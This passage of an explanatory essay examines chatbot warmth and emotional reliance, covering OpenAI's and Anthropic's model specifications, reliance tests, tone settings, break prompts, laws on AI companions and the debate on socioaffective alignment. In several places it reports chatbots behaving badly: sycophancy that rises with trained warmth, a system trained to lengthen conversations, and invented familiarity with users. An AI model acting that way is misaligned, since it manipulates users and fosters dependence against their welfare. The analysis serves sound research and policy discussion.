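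Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice. Mowshowitz regrets the removal of wording about kindness and loving humanity, and argues that OpenAI was wrong to treat such things as matters of style. If a model's warmth comes partly from a general concern for people, removing that concern and letting users set the tone could produce a chatbot that sounds caring on request but is less careful about their welfare, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

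Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a section called "consider context carefully", on how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information, and should use that history silently or naturally where it can. The warning against overgeneralising would discourage a chatbot from saying "you always get like this" when its records show only two exams.

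The advice to use memories silently is more doubtful. A reply that draws on a note without mentioning it may read better, but the user can't tell whether the chatbot remembered or guessed. Saying "You told me in March that you dread exams" is clumsier, but it lets the user check the claim and brings a private record closer to common ground.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a somewhat different approach. It allows Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. It also says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is, whom we return to because they do us good, not because we feel compelled.

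Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as concerned with character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a rule against pet names than whether it has good judgement. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. A question such as "Would this person endorse relying on me?" applies to almost any case, though a model that sees only the chats has little evidence to answer it.

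These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so it also has to test the models.

### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the updated model, states that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. These percentages don't show how often the model still fails, which depends on how often the old one did. If the old model had failed in 50 of 100 difficult conversations, the new one would fail in about 10 to 18, but if the old one had failed in only 5, the new one would fail in 1 or 2.

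The update came with a new test called Emotional Reliance. Other language models grade a model's replies in conversations that raise the issue, and the score is the share of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The company now treats such reliance as a safety risk, and clinicians helped it define unhealthy attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI made the test part of its standard pre-release checks.

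OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model should not encourage users of any age to form relationships with it that are exclusive or create dependency. With users who are or seem to be under 18, it should also refuse romantic role play and never present itself as a substitute for relationships with people. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of tests for this age group, including emotional reliance. The largest gains were in the categories covering eating disorders and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

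OpenAI built these tests from some of the hardest conversations it had seen, so the scores don't show how often a model encourages dependence in ordinary use. The best guide to the problem's frequency is OpenAI's estimate, cited in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), that 0.15% of users (1,500 per million) send messages that may indicate heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate leaves out attached users who don't show it in their messages.

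The tests also measure what the model writes, not how it affects the user. A kind reply that recommends talking to a friend can pass easily, but the user may still return to the chatbot every night and never call the friend. In the British trial, ordinary friendliness was enough to make people sadder when the conversations ended. To detect such effects, a developer would have to follow consenting users and periodically ask them about the chatbot and the other people in their lives. OpenAI did something like this in its 2025 study with MIT, but a four-week trial takes too long to repeat before every release.

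### Letting users set the tone

A tone setting lets people choose how familiar an assistant sounds. Developers can easily add one with a line in the system prompt, and people who like the familiar manner can keep it. OpenAI has offered selectable personalities in ChatGPT since it released GPT-5.

Letting users choose a chatbot's tone has two weaknesses. People who never open the settings get the default, so the company still decides how most conversations sound. The people most drawn to a chatbot for companionship may well choose the warmest option. Axios warns that tailoring both tone and memory to an individual can create false intimacy or reinforce what the person already believes.

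OpenAI told Axios that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours in a model, and that it can train and test them separately. But in the warmth experiment, training five models only to sound warmer also made them more likely to accept a user's mistakes. Strengthening the "loving" vector in Claude had a similar effect. These results suggest that warmth and sycophancy tend to increase together unless a developer works to keep them separate, though they don't prove OpenAI wrong. A company that adds a friendlier setting should therefore test whether the model agrees with users' false beliefs in that setting.

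Choosing a chatbot's personality may itself make it seem more like a person. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with eight sliders for traits such as vibrancy, decency and subservience. Participants set all eight at the start and could then change one at each turn. They discussed a looming deadline, a nightmare and how to lead a difficult team with the chatbot. They valued the control, but they also saw the chatbot as more humanlike and trusted it more.

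This was a small study of a prototype, and the sliders offered much more than a choice between warm and cool. Still, it suggests that some settings might make a chatbot seem to have a character. A slider marked "neuroticism" implies that there is a character to adjust, whereas a thermostat's dial does not. Plainer labels, such as "brief" or "asks before advising", might let people control the chatbot's manner without that implication.

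A tone setting changes only how a chatbot sounds. A user who picks a formal tone may get "It is usual for you to feel this way before an important event", which implies as much knowledge of the user as a casual version would.

### Break prompts

ChatGPT now shows gentle prompts to take breaks, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. The Astra system card describes a similar measure for teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods. A break prompt interrupts the conversation, which may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change the chatbot's manner.

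A prompt that appears after two or three hours of continuous use won't reach most people who are becoming attached. Participants in the British trial had only short conversations each day, yet those with friendlier versions were sadder to stop. People in the trial by MIT and OpenAI also used the chatbot only briefly. The typical participant in either study would probably never have seen the prompt. It would reach some of the people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot, who may need it most but may also be the quickest to dismiss it.

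A prompt triggered by a pattern across days would reach more people, such as someone who has talked to a chatbot about personal matters every night for a month. It would also require more surveillance, because the product would have to record and classify intimate conversations to detect the pattern.

### Reminders that the chatbot is a machine

Some products go further and repeatedly remind users that they are talking to a machine, and some laws now require this. The argument is that a chatbot that writes like a person constantly gives users evidence that someone is there, and a reminder gives them a little evidence against this. Children and adults who believe that some AI system is already sentient may need reminders most. A notice is also easy to add and doesn't change the rest of the conversation.

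The main doubt about reminding users that a chatbot is an AI is whether it tells them anything new. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program. The people interviewed about their AI partners also knew they were programs, and loved them anyway. In the German study of closeness, the AI label seemed to reduce how close people felt at the start more than it slowed the growth of closeness. A reminder halfway through a months-long relationship may therefore have less effect than a clear label at the start.

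Reminders could also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Someone with friends can easily ignore "You are talking to an AI", but someone who has no one else to talk to may take it to mean that nobody is listening. The reminder may also interrupt a confession because three hours have passed. Some of these users may feel more alone afterwards, or stop before they have said that they are in danger. The evidence for this worry is indirect. In the experiments on labels, people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI, and Replika users were distressed when their companions suddenly turned cold.

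But the evidence on labels is mixed. In the experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, people who thought their support came from an AI were less afraid of being judged. A reminder might therefore make it easier for an ashamed user to confide, which could bring relief but could also lead that user to rely on the chatbot more. In these experiments, participants were told once who or what they were dealing with, and most were not isolated. A useful trial would recruit lonely users, show repeated reminders to a random half, and measure distress and contact with other people over several months.

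Many users already know that a chatbot isn't human, so the reminder "I am not human" gives them no new information. But in the British trial, a friendly manner made even chatbots without memory seem more personalised. A sentence such as "I can't see our earlier chats, so I don't know how the last exam went" would correct that impression. The chatbot can say this when the subject comes up instead of on a timer, and the user can then supply what is missing. It is also less likely to sound like a rejection, because it is about what the chatbot has on record, not whether anyone cares.

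### What the laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services in December 2025. For China, the table lists the draft's provisions, which could differ from the final text.

| | When users must see a notice | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
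| New York | At the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| California | Whenever a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human; for users known to be minors, also at least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm; measures against sexual content for minors; annual reports from July 2027 |
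| China (draft) | At first use, on logging in again and on signs of over-reliance; a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use | Separate consent before training on users' conversations; an easy way to leave; a guardian's consent before minors use emotional companionship services |

The two American laws also differ in who can enforce them. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $15,000 a day. California lets people who have suffered an injury sue the operator themselves, for at least $1,000 per violation.

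Both American laws mostly address what the user believes. They require notices that the chatbot is not a person, and suicide protocols for the worst outcomes, but an operator can comply with both laws and still have its chatbot talk to every new user like an old friend. California's general duty to disclose is also narrower than it may look. Adults who sign up for an app that calls itself an AI companion are unlikely to be misled into thinking they are talking to a human, so the operator may never owe them a notice.

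California's definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. This could include a general-purpose assistant, even one sold for drafting letters. New York's definition covers systems that keep information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

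New York's definition, read literally, could miss a chatbot that invents familiarity, because such a chatbot doesn't need to keep information from earlier sessions. A chatbot that assumes how the user feels also has less need to ask. The definition describes a product that gathers real information about users and shows an interest in them. That fits companion apps reasonably well but covers only part of what makes users feel known.

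China's draft rules cover earlier stages of a chatbot's development. The consent rule applies to training data, which is where Lee Luda's developer went wrong. The draft would also bar companies from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence, which is relevant to systems trained to lengthen conversations. That goal would be hard to prove unless the company had written it down. Notices would appear when users show signs of over-reliance, which is better targeted than using a timer, but a company can detect those signs only by monitoring what people confide.

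None of these provisions covers unsupported claims such as "You always get like this". Writing one that did would be hard, because a regulator could not tell from the reply whether the claim was true.

### Should a chatbot act as a friend?

The arguments over remedies stem from a disagreement about whether a chatbot should present itself as a friend at all. One position is that it shouldn't, even if users enjoy it. A chatbot that calls itself your friend implies that you share a past, that it cares about you and that it would inconvenience itself to help you. A new user has no past with the chatbot, and there is no good evidence that it cares. The idea of inconvenience hardly applies, because a chatbot loses nothing by talking with you late into the night.

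Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, add the practical reason that people who trust a human-like system and grow attached to it may give up private information, rely on it too much or become easier to manipulate. They cite research on voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which mostly ran on handwritten rules and scripted jokes. Users who felt affection for their assistant were reluctant to replace it with one that was just as capable. A chatbot's influence is riskier than that of a friend with nothing to sell, because the chatbot belongs to a company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company does not aim to maximise revenue or time spent that doesn't benefit the user, but Chai Research openly trained its system to keep people talking.

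The opposing position is that the right kind of warmth can be good for people. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) makes this case most carefully. Hannah Kirk later led the British trial, and Iason Gabriel is also one of Akbulut's co-authors, so the two sides aren't hostile to each other.

"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what people want or value. Kirk and colleagues point out that the usual methods treat those wants as fixed in advance and independent of the system. That assumption fails when someone talks to the same chatbot every day, because the conversations help to shape what the person wants. A user who wanted help with a cover letter may later want company. If the chatbot then provides company, it satisfies a preference that it helped to create. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment"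 for how well a system behaves within a relationship in which it and the user influence each other.

"Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment" describes three conflicts within a single person: between feeling better now and being better off later, between accepting influence and remaining independent, and between having an AI's company and keeping human ties. It calls for systems that support people's basic psychological needs and don't exploit them. On this view, it matters little whether the chatbot "really" has a relationship with the user, because the user's perception of one is enough to affect how they live.

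Kirk and colleagues also observe that recommendation systems have a lot of information about us, yet few people feel close to the algorithm that picks their videos. This supports the distinction between being known and feeling known. The researchers still expect memory to deepen relationships, because a chatbot that has built up unique knowledge of someone becomes harder to replace.

An invented example shows the conflict between now and later. One chatbot only comforts a lonely user. The first evening is worth 5 points to the user, but each evening also makes the user a little less likely to call a friend, which lowers the value of every later evening by 0.2. A second chatbot comforts the user and also encourages the call, which is less pleasant, and every evening with it is worth 4. After *n* evenings the totals are

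comfort only: 5*n* − 0.1*n*(*n* − 1)

comfort and encouragement: 4*n*

After a week, the first chatbot leads by 30.8 to 28. The totals are equal after 11 evenings, and after 28 evenings the second chatbot leads by 112 to 64.4. Raters who compare single replies would choose the first chatbot, and it would also win a one-week trial. A developer who wants the higher total over the month has to train on something other than immediate reactions.

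The real figures might be quite different. The British trial found no clear effect of friendliness on emotional or social health after a month, good or bad, so the effect assumed in the example may be much too large. The trial doesn't support the fear that a friendly manner by itself does broad harm within a month, or the hope that it does lasting good.

A second difficulty for Kirk and colleagues is who decides what a person's long-term interests are. A chatbot that keeps suggesting you call your sister may be trying to help, but it may also know nothing about her. The new Model Spec tries to address this in passages that Mowshowitz quotes. It criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but the user decides. This rules out quietly becoming warmer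 to keep users or cooler for their own good.

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from OpenAI's staff, describes a middle position it calls "warmth without selfhood". The chatbot can be kind and attentive, but its makers don't give it a personal history, feelings of its own or a wish to preserve itself. The essay focuses on how conscious a model seems, because research can measure this and because it affects people whether or not the model is conscious. It acknowledges that even users who are certain an AI isn't conscious can become deeply attached to it. Removing signs of a self may therefore prevent false beliefs about the chatbot without preventing dependence. It also doesn't stop the chatbot from presuming to know the user, since it can say "You always get through it" without claiming anything about itself.

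The two sides disagree most about people with few alternatives. Consider a housebound man whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot. Those who object to artificial friends want the chatbot to be courteous but never claim to be his friend, which may deprive him of the part he values most. Those who favour aligned warmth want it to encourage other ties, which helps only if he has someone to call or a service that will visit. Most trials have recruited students or the general public, and in the trial with first-year students, the human alternative was a classmate who was also looking for friends.
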